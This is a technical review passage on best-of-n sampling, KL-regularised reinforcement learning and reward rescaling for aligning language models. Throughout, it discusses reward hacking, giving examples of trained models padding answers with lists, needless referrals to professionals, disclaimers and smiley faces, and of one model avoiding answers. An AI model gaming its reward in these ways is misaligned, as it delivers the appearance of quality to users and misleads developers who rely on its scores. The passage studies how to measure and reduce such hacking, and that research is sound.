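This is the familiar formula, but it measures the divergence between distributions over numbers, and the model outputs answers. All the numbers in one stretch give the same answer, and merging outcomes can never increase a KL divergence, so the formula is an upper bound on the divergence between distributions over answers.

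With two equally likely answers and $n=4$, the formula gives 0.636. The exact value is

$$\tfrac{15}{16}\log\tfrac{15}{8}+\tfrac{1}{16}\log\tfrac{1}{8}\approx 0.459$$

However large $n$ is, best-of-n can at most return the better answer every time, so the exact divergence never exceeds $\log 2\approx 0.693$. The formula's value keeps growing with $n$ and reaches 5.9 at $n=1{,}000$.

The formula is accurate when repeated answers are unlikely. Beirami and colleagues prove that its error is at most $2n(n-1)$ times the chance that two independent samples are the same answer. If that chance is one in a million, the error at $n=16$ is below 0.0005. The formula therefore suits long, open-ended answers, but it doesn't suit a question like "What is the capital of France?", where its value was already clearly too high at about $n=20$ with Google's Gemma 9B model. So published comparisons that relied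 on the formula have, if anything, made best-of-n look worse than it is.

For cases with likely repeats, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that uses $\varepsilon$, the reference model's probability of the answer that best-of-n returned:

$$d_n(\varepsilon)=(1-\varepsilon)^n\Big(\log n+(n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon)-\tfrac{n-1}{n}\Big)+\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\big)\log\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}$$

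The new formula treats the returned answer as the best one possible, occupying the top $\varepsilon$ of the line, and treats the rest of the line as if no answer there could repeat. For very unlikely answers it matches the old formula. In the two-answer example it gives 0.499 at $n=4$, much closer to the true value. A single estimate can be noisy when a rare, high-scoring answer may or may not turn up, so averaging over several runs helps.

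### How often the chosen answer wins

Best-of-n beats a fresh answer from the reference model at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, counting ties as half a win. Without ties, each of the $n+1$ answers is equally likely to be the best, so the fresh answer is the best $1/(n+1)$ of the time. Ties lower the win rate. At $n=4$ the limit is 0.8, but the win rate in the two-answer example is 0.719 because both sides often give the same answer.

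The returns diminish quickly. Without ties, increasing $n$ from 16 to 64 takes four times the computation but raises the win rate only from 94% to 98.5%, while the divergence rises from 1.8 to 3.2.

### Two conjectures

Beirami and colleagues left two conjectures unproven. The first is that the estimator, averaged over returned answers, is never below the true divergence, which held in tens of thousands of random tests. The second is that the win rate at any given divergence is at most what best-of-n achieves when answers never repeat. Neither conjecture seems to have a published proof or refutation, but short calculations settle both.

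The conjecture about the estimator is true. Let $K(a/b)$ be the KL divergence between a density proportional to $v^{n-1}$ and a uniform density on the stretch from $a$ to $b$, which depends only on the ratio $a/b$. Merging that stretch into one answer lowers the old formula's value by $(b^n-a^n)K(a/b)$. With $\varepsilon=b-a$, the estimator's average subtracts only $(b^n-a^n)(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n)K(1-\varepsilon)$ for the same answer. Since $b\le 1$, the ratio $a/b$ is at most $1-\varepsilon$. $K$ falls as its ratio rises, so the estimator never subtracts too much. To check that $K$ falls, set $t=\log(b/a)$ and differentiate, which reduces the claim to

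$$2\sinh\tfrac{(n-1)t}{2}\,\sinh\tfrac{nt}{2}\;\ge\;n(n-1)\,t\,\sinh\tfrac{t}{2}$$

This follows from $\sinh z\ge z$ and $\sinh nz\ge n\sinh z$.

The conjectured ceiling on the win rate is false, but only by a small margin. Suppose a prompt has four possible answers with probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, ordered from worst to best. Best-of-2 returns them with probabilities 0.16, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36. Its win rate is 0.6520 at a divergence of 0.1592, slightly above the ceiling of 0.6508 at that divergence. This small difference hardly affects the curve's use as a guide.

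### Reinforcement learning and thresholds

The exact solution of KL-regularised reinforcement learning gives the highest expected reward possible at a given divergence from the original model, and best-of-n comes close. Yang and colleagues proved in 2024 that the two converge for long answers under simplifying assumptions, and Gui and colleagues found only a small gap in win rate when every answer is very unlikely. Beirami and colleagues note that best-of-n has often beaten reinforcement learning in experiments, which is possible because training only approximates the exact solution.

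Yang's result assumed that a model chooses each token, or piece of text, independently of the others. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, extended it to models in which each token depends on a limited amount of preceding text. But $n$ has to grow exponentially with the answer's length. At a divergence of 0.1 per token, a 100-token answer needs about 22,000 samples. The convergence is also per token, so the complete answers may still differ.

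A developer could instead keep sampling until an answer's reward reaches a threshold. If a share $w$ of the reference model's answers reaches the threshold, this method takes $1/w$ draws on average, has a divergence of $\log(1/w)$, and wins $1-w/2$ of the time. The table compares three ways to reach a win rate of 80% when answers almost never repeat. The first row is reinforcement learning with an answer's rank as the reward, which is optimal for win rate.

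| Method | KL divergence | Average answers drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Exact KL-regularised solution | 0.617 | not applicable |
| Best-of-4 | 0.636 | 4 |
| Sampling until an answer is in the top 40% | 0.916 | 2.5 |

Threshold sampling drifts further because it excludes everything below the cut-off and then makes no distinction among the answers above it. But it needs less computation. With an average of four draws, a threshold at the top quarter wins 87.5% of the time, against 80% for best-of-4. Beirami and colleagues suggest that combining the two methods might give the best trade-off between computation, reward and divergence, but they leave the question open.

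### When the reward model is wrong

All these win rates use the same reward to pick the answer and to judge it. If a reward model assigned scores at random, best-of-4 would still win 80% of comparisons by those scores, but only half by true quality. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) likewise points out that a high win rate doesn't guarantee a small loss of true reward when the learned and true rewards differ.

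Best-of-n can make a bad answer much more likely even when the KL divergence is modest, because it can multiply an answer's probability by almost $n$. If one in a thousand of the model's answers is bad but scores higher than all the others, best-of-64 returns a bad answer 6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the damage. Let $\varepsilon$ now be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference model's answers, and let $C$ measure how much a better model would have to favour answers that the reference model rarely gives. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of that better model's true reward by at most

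$$\frac{C}{n}+\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

More samples make it more likely that a good answer is among them, which shrinks the left-hand term. The other term grows because errors can be concentrated. If all the error falls on one answer in $n$, the error there can be $\sqrt n$ times $\varepsilon$, and best-of-n will probably find that answer.

Even with the best $n$, the worst-case loss shrinks only as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the best possible method achieves $\varepsilon$. When the error $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, these rates give roughly 0.01 and 0.001. Huang and colleagues reach the better rate with a method in which an answer's probability rises only linearly with its reward, rather than exponentially as in KL-regularised reinforcement learning. The method's guarantee does not weaken as the number of samples increases.

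In their experiments, the gain from best-of-n depended heavily on the reward model. They took 8,192 samples per question from Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with the language model alone, but with the two strongest it raised accuracy by 12% and 13%. The new method raised accuracy by 0.9% with the weakest reward model, which is within the margin of error, and made little difference with the strong ones. But the theory already predicts that a well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal when answers are simply right or wrong, as they are in mathematics.

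Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favorable conclusion about best-of-n by measuring win rate under the true reward. By this measure, best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The results differ because a rare, disastrous answer can greatly lower the average reward, but can lower the win rate by no more than its own probability. Best-of-n still gets worse if $n$ is too large. To prevent this, they draw many answers and return a random one from the top $1/M$, which is in effect threshold sampling. This method moves the model further than best-of-n does for the same win rate, but it never multiplies an answer's probability by much more than $M$, however many samples a developer draws.

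### Finding the point to stop

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, look for the value of $n$ at which true reward peaks. In the usual picture of reward hacking, quality rises with the score up to some point and falls after it. Expected true reward then either moves in one direction as $n$ grows or has a single turning point. They state that this holds whatever the true reward is, which is too general. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers between the 40th and 50th percentiles of the score, or between the 99th and 99.5th, and 0 for all others. Its average falls from 0.105 at $n=1$ to 0.045 at $n=5$, rises to 0.24 at $n=100$, and drops below 0.01 at $n=1{,}000$.

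Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the turning point from a sample of answers with both learned and true rewards. It can also tune soft best-of-n, which chooses among the $n$ answers at random but favours higher scores. According to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), this method approaches the exact KL-regularised solution for a fixed strength of preference, and the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

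In one test, Khalaf and colleagues used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the learned reward wrong only for the top 5% of scores. From about $n=50$, tuned soft best-of-n earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. The drawback is that the tuning needs true rewards from a stronger judge or from people. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) extends the idea by also tuning the weight on the reference model and allowing negative weights on rewards. In its test on multiple-choice questions about images, a usually wrong reward became useful as evidence against the answers it scored highly.

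Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, avoid needing true rewards by penalising unfamiliar answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers, and subtract the network's prediction error from the reward model's score. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, ordinary best-of-n peaked at 79.3% accuracy and fell to 71.5% at $n=512$. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at $n=512$.

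On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, accuracy with the reward model fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. With the penalty added, it ended at 11.0%, but the penalty alone gave 22.1%. So the gain came largely from preferring typical answers, and the reward model lowered accuracy. The network also learns what is typical from the language model's answers, so it has the same limitation as a KL penalty.

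### Rewarding each step

Best-of-n scores only complete answers, so it uses as much computation on a solution that goes wrong in its first line as on a correct one. *Rewarding Progress* (2024), led by Setlur, scores each step of a mathematical solution by how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer. A step that raises that chance from 30% to 50% gets a progress score of 0.2. A search can use these scores to drop unpromising solutions early and extend better ones.

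Setlur, Nagpal and their co-authors trained verifiers to predict this progress. Searching with them was over 8% more accurate than ranking complete answers with an ordinary reward model, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. When they used progress as a reward in reinforcement learning, accuracy was more than 6% higher than with training on final answers alone, and training needed a sixth to a fifth as many samples. These gains are measured in correct final answers, so unlike the win rates above, they don't depend on the verifier's scores.

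Estimating the chance of success requires a language model, called the "prover", to finish the solution, and the paper argues that the prover should differ from the model being improved. A very strong prover recovers from almost any bad step, and a very weak one fails whatever the step, so neither helps distinguish good steps from bad. A prover between those extremes can help even if it is weaker than the model being improved.

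## Can rescaling the reward reduce reward hacking?

Best-of-n sampling with one reward model uses only the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses their size. A developer can therefore apply an increasing function to the scores to change the result of training without changing the ranking of answers to a prompt. If the function flattens the top of the scale, an answer that already scores well gains little from a higher score.

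### Aiming to beat a reference answer

There are endless increasing functions to choose from. Wang and colleagues derive one by first stating a goal, which is that the aligned model should answer as the reference model would if it gave only good answers. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of good answers is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,P(\text{good}\mid x,y)$$

KL-regularised reinforcement learning with a reward $u$ and $\beta=1$ has the exact solution $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{u}$, up to a normalising constant. If $u$ is the logarithm of the probability that an answer is good, this solution is the reference policy conditioned on the answer being good. Other values of $\beta$ raise the probability that the answer is good to the power $1/\beta$, which makes the selection stricter when $\beta<1$ and looser when $\beta>1$.

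They call an answer good if an annotator would prefer it to a chosen reference answer to the same prompt. If the reference answer scores $r_{\text{ref}}(x)$, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability directly, and the transformed reward is

$$u(x,y)=\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

The subtraction also removes the arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry rewards for each prompt. The slope of the curve equals the chance that the reference answer would still win, so the transformed reward rises almost one for one with the raw reward far below the reference and is nearly flat far above it.

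Suppose annotators would prefer one answer to the reference 99% of the time, and another 99.9% of the time. The two answers' raw rewards differ by about 2.3, so at $\beta=1$ optimisation multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about 10. If the reference is already good, a reader would hardly notice the difference between the two answers, and Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can measure it. With the transformed reward, the factor is $0.999/0.99\approx1.01$.

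The contrast is starker at the KL penalties used in their experiments, which were much weaker than $\beta=1$. For helpfulness, the weakest penalties they tried were about 0.09 with the raw reward and 0.02 with the transformed one. At those settings, the exact solutions would multiply the second answer's relative probability by over 200 billion with the raw reward and by 1.6 with the transformed one.

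### Being good in every respect

Developers often want an answer to be both helpful and harmless, and they usually add up two weighted rewards. A very high score for one property can then make up for a poor score on the other. Suppose one answer beats the helpfulness reference and the harmlessness reference 90% of the time each, while another beats the helpfulness reference 45% of the time and the harmlessness reference 99% of the time. Both answers have the same total raw reward, so optimisation doesn't favour either.

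Adding transformed rewards means multiplying probabilities. The balanced answer is good in both respects with probability $0.9\times0.9=0.81$, and the lopsided one with probability $0.45\times0.99\approx0.45$. At $\beta=1$, optimisation therefore favours the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that, for a given prompt and answer, judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent. The assumption can hold even if helpful answers are harmful more often than unhelpful ones, but it fails if, for instance, annotators who find an answer offensive also mark it down for helpfulness. If an answer has an 80% chance of being judged helpful and an 80% chance of being judged harmless, independence gives a 64% chance of both, but the real figure could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. Separate reward models for the two properties can't determine where in that range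 it falls.

### Results in training

Wang and colleagues tested the transformation on Anthropic's public data of human preferences between assistant replies. They used reward models with 220 million parameters and a small PaLM-2 language model. For harmlessness, the reference answers were variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they estimated the 85th percentile of the scores of the reference model's own answers.

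The transformed reward gave a higher win rate than the raw one at every level of KL divergence, as judged by both a larger T5 reward model and a prompted PaLM-2 model. At a similar divergence, the answers' scores were also less spread out, with fewer very low and very high scores. So the transformation seems to have improved answers to neglected prompts and limited the pursuit of very high scores.

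The transformed reward also made two specific hacks much less common. One was the list format that Eisenstein and colleagues had found. The other appeared in harmlessness training, where the language model's answers increasingly included advice to consult a doctor, therapist or lawyer, whatever the question. The count for the second hack included any answer that named one of seven professions or roles, so it would also have included sensible referrals.

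When the two rewards were combined, an answer counted as a win only if it beat the reference model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Adding transformed rewards produced more wins than the best weighted sum of raw rewards, both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling for $n$ up to 191. At low divergence from the reference model there is little hacking to prevent, so the gain probably comes from favouring balanced answers. The gap grew much wider at high divergence, as the language model hacked the raw rewards. Weighted sums made the hacking worse because they pushed the language model toward very high harmlessness scores, and it then compensated by exploiting the helpfulness reward model more.

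Neither part of the transformation improved results on its own. Subtracting the reference score made no difference, as the theory predicts, because a constant for each prompt cancels in the exact solution. Applying the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference score of zero did worse than using the raw reward. A score of zero may be excellent for one prompt and poor for another, so the curve flattens too early on some prompts and too late on others.

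An outside test was less favourable. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, compared the model's answers from before and after reinforcement learning. The table shows win rates on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, adjusted for answer length, after one pass through the training data.

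| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Log-sigmoid of centred score | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled between running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of centred score | 70.8% |

The log-sigmoid avoided the collapse seen with the raw score. Without the length adjustment, the model trained with it had a win rate of 53.8%, and its score on another benchmark, MT-Bench, rose from 4.56 before reinforcement learning to 4.82. But during training, the reward model's score kept rising while the win rate on test prompts fell.

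The best method, Fu and colleagues' own, leaves out the logarithm, so the reward has a floor as well as a ceiling, while the log-sigmoid can fall without limit. It also centres the score on individual reference answers, whereas their version of the log-sigmoid used an estimated 85th percentile. They argue that large rewards destabilise the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict future reward. Their method helped less with GRPO, which has no critic, and this supports their argument. Some of the benefit of rescaling may therefore come from steadier training rather than from a better definition of the goal.

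### A curve from economics

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, take their curve from the Inada conditions, a set of assumptions about how people value goods. A first loaf of bread is worth a great deal to someone who is starving, and each further loaf is worth less. The version that did best in their tuning, for a reward $r$ and threshold $\tau$, was

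$$f(r)=\begin{cases}\log(1+r-\tau) & \text{if } r>\tau\\ 2(r-\tau) & \text{if } r\le\tau\end{cases}$$

A loss below the threshold counts double, and gains above it count for less and less. This only loosely resembles the economic theory, because the Inada conditions require the slope to become infinite at the bottom, and here it is only 2.

They applied this curve to a harmlessness reward, added an untransformed helpfulness reward, and trained Gemma 2B. With a larger Gemma model as judge, the resulting model won 75% of the harmlessness comparisons against an ordinarily trained model that were not ties, though 55% were ties. Its win rate on helpfulness was 52%. The ordinarily trained model had learned to add smiley faces, "I hope this helps!" and irrelevant medical disclaimers, which were absent from the examples produced by the model trained on the transformed reward.

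The result depended heavily on the settings. Without the double penalty, the helpfulness win rate fell to 7%, because the language model often avoided answering. Without the flattening above the threshold, helpfulness rose to 60% and harmlessness fell to 65%, so the penalty mattered more than the flattening.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard a single threshold for all prompts as more principled and scalable than a reference score for each prompt. This is hard to reconcile with the arbitrary constants in Bradley-Terry rewards, which can differ between prompts. It is also hard to reconcile with the poor results Wang and colleagues got from a fixed reference of zero, the same threshold that Maura-Rivero and colleagues chose. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also trained at only one KL weight. Flattening the reward weakens it relative to the KL penalty, so some of the improvement may come from less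 optimisation.

### Replacing scores with ranks

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, remove the scale altogether. Their calibrated reward is the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that score lower, with ties counting as half:

$$C(x,y)=P_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(x,z)<r(x,y)\big]+\tfrac12P_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(x,z)=r(x,y)\big]$$

An answer that outscores 90% of the reference model's answers gets 0.9, whatever the raw scores were. Any increasing transformation of the raw reward, including the log-sigmoid, leaves $C$ unchanged. If no two answers tie, the reference model's calibrated rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt.

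In practice, they draw 100 answers per prompt from the reference model before training and count how many a new answer beats. With 95% probability, the estimates for a prompt are all within 0.14 of the true ranks. An answer that beats all 100 gets the maximum of 1, so raising its score further does not increase the language model's reward.

Ranks also connect reinforcement learning to best-of-n sampling. When answers never repeat or tie, the answer chosen by best-of-n has the distribution $n\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,C(x,y)^{n-1}$, because it must score higher than the $n-1$ others.

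Now take $\log C$ as the reward in KL-regularised reinforcement learning. The exact solution is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\log C(x,y)/\beta}=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,C(x,y)^{1/\beta}$$

Best-of-$n$ is the exact solution for the reward $\log C$ when the KL weight is $\beta=1/(n-1)$, so best-of-4 corresponds to a weight of 1/3. This reward closely resembles the log-sigmoid reward because both are the logarithm of a probability of winning, against a random answer from the reference model for $\log C$ and against a fixed answer for the log-sigmoid.

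The match is only approximate when answers repeat. With two equally likely answers, $C$ is 0.25 for the worse one and 0.75 for the better one. The exact solution at $\beta=1/3$ returns the worse answer 1 time in 28, but best-of-4 returns it 1 time in 16.

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the same ranks to calculate the normalising constant in the exact solution. This constant is normally too hard to compute, so methods like DPO work with pairs of answers, where it cancels. Because the ranks are evenly spread, the constant is $\beta(e^{1/\beta}-1)$ for every prompt, and developers can train on individual answers with individual scores.

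### Training for the way a model will be used

For a system that draws, say, four answers and shows the best, Balashankar and colleagues maximise the win rate after selection, minus the usual KL penalty. Both the aligned model and the reference model draw several answers. This goal fits such a system better than training each single answer to be good on average. They prove that some transformed reward always gives the optimal language model. With no selection step, that reward is $C$.

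For best-of-n, they derive the optimal transformation numerically. Because ranks are evenly spread for any model, they can do this on a toy problem and reuse the result. The simple function $e^{10C}$ is almost optimal for best-of-4. It is about 55 times as steep at the 90th percentile as at the median, which makes sense because a mediocre answer matters little if a better one will probably replace it. They also consider an attacker who resamples until the model produces something harmful. In that case the worst of the $n$ answers matters, and $-e^{-10C}$ emphasizes the bottom of the scale.

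They trained PaLM-2 models on Anthropic's data and on Reddit summaries, and used a larger PaLM-2 reward model as the judge. Compared with the best existing method, the win rate improved by up to 3% for best-of-4 helpfulness, 8% for best-of-4 summaries and 5% for harmlessness judged on the worst of four answers. With no selection step, plain calibrated rewards did better than existing methods on the assistant tasks and about as well on summaries.

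GRPO also compares each answer with others to the same prompt, but it samples them repeatedly during training, while InfAlign has the advantage of collecting them only once. In a restricted comparison with 100 answers per prompt and one round of GRPO's outer loop, InfAlign won more often than GRPO on best-of-4 and about equally often on single answers. This does not establish that InfAlign would beat full GRPO, which updates the model that supplies the comparison answers as training proceeds. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) combines the two ideas in a framework that also covers majority voting among answers.

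The best-of-n transformation works against the log-sigmoid's main benefit. Wang and colleagues flatten the top of the reward scale because reward models are least reliable there, but $e^{10C}$ is steepest at the top. The reward is still bounded, but training pushes hardest towards the answers most likely to be overrated. The judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward model, so it could have missed some of the resulting hacking.

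### Errors that rescaling leaves in place

Suppose a bad answer scores 5 above the reference because the reward model overrates it, while a good answer scores 2 above. At $\beta=1$, the raw reward favours the bad answer by a factor of 20. The log-sigmoid cuts the factor to 1.13, but the bad answer still ranks higher. No increasing function can reverse the order, so rescaling can only weaken the incentive to exploit the error.

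The log-sigmoid gives less protection when scores are below the reference. If a hack raises a poor answer's score from 4 below the reference to the reference itself, the raw reward makes the answer 55 times more likely, and the log-sigmoid still makes it 28 times more likely. Training therefore still strongly rewards a hack that makes bad answers look acceptable.

With a single reward, best-of-n returns the same answers before and after any such transformation. Sriraman and Block found that best-of-n remains open to reward hacking even when judged by win rate, and they had to change the selection rule. Wang and colleagues improved best-of-n, but only by combining two rewards, where rescaling changes the order of the totals.

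The same reasoning casts doubt on an experiment in *InfAlign*. Balashankar and colleagues added "Sorry, I can't help you with that" to the start of preferred answers in the harmlessness training data, and "Sure" in the helpfulness data. They then tested reward models on pairs where the rejected answer had the phrase instead. Calibrated reward models were more accurate, which they take as evidence that calibration reduces reward hacking. But they prove that calibration never reverses the order of two answers, so apart from ties it cannot change which answer in a pair a given reward model prefers. Something else must explain the improvement, perhaps a difference in how they trained the calibrated models. They also measured only the reward models' accuracy and did not optimise a language model against them.

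The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that reshaping a reward fails under very aggressive optimisation, and recommends combining it with limits on drift.

### Designing the reward as a game

In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ask which reward a developer should supply if the language model will respond by solving the KL-regularised problem. They treat this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other then makes the best reply. The developer moves first, choosing any reward between 0 and a limit $B$ to maximise average user utility.

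The best rescaling gives $B$ to every answer above a threshold and 0 to every answer below it. The threshold is the average that the aligned model will reach, because making an answer more likely raises the average only if the answer is better than the average. The threshold differs from prompt to prompt, and developers can estimate it from a few samples.

In their example, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values these at 1 and 2. Using those values as rewards at $\beta=1$ raises the neutral share to 23%. Rewards of 0 and 3 raise it to 69%, but keeping the original rewards and cutting $\beta$ to 1/3 would give the same result. More generally, the exact solution with the user's true values gives the highest average utility for any given KL divergence. The threshold is optimal only because the game limits the range of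 the reward rather than the KL divergence.

Nagpal and colleagues soften the threshold into a sigmoid, much like Fu and colleagues' but with a different centre. They tested it on methods that steer 8-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models during generation. On average, GPT-4 rated the resulting answers at least as good as those from unshaped rewards 67% of the time. That figure counts every tie as a success, so two equally good methods would also score above 50%. In one setting, centring the sigmoid on the estimated threshold gave slightly higher rewards than centring it on the reference model's average, and capping the reward sometimes did worse than leaving it unchanged.

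### When one score cannot describe people's preferences

The log-sigmoid treats $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$ as a real probability of winning, which is right only if the Bradley-Terry model fits. Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, examines that assumption using the Cox model from survival analysis. In medicine, the hazard is the death rate at a given moment among patients still alive. The Cox model assumes the ratio between two patients' hazards stays constant over time.

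Replace survival time with the utility $U$ that an answer has for a randomly chosen person. If the hazard at utility level $u$ is $\lambda_0(u)e^{-r}$, where $\lambda_0$ is the same for all answers, then a higher reward means that the answer's utility tends to "survive" to higher levels. For two independent utilities, the chance that the second is higher is

$$P(U_2>U_1)=\frac{e^{-r_1}}{e^{-r_1}+e^{-r_2}}=\sigma(r_2-r_1)$$

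This is the Bradley-Terry model, and $\lambda_0$ cancels out. Nagpal makes the connection for rankings of any length, using the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer lists. For lists of three or more, the formulas match exactly only if lower values are better, as with the running time of a program.

Proportional hazards imply that the better of two answers is at least as likely to exceed any level of utility. Divisive answers break this condition. Suppose half of all people would rate an answer 5 out of 5 and the other half would rate it 1, while everyone rates a second answer 3 and a third answer 4. The divisive answer wins half its comparisons with each of the others, so the Bradley-Terry model would have to give all three the same reward. But everyone prefers the third answer to the second, so no set of rewards fits these preferences. Rescaling the rewards afterwards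 doesn't help.

Nagpal suggests collecting some absolute ratings alongside the comparisons. An existing method from survival analysis would use these data to estimate $\lambda_0$ and recover the distribution of utility for each answer, including the absolute level that comparisons leave undetermined. The monograph is purely theoretical and does not test how much this would improve a reward model.
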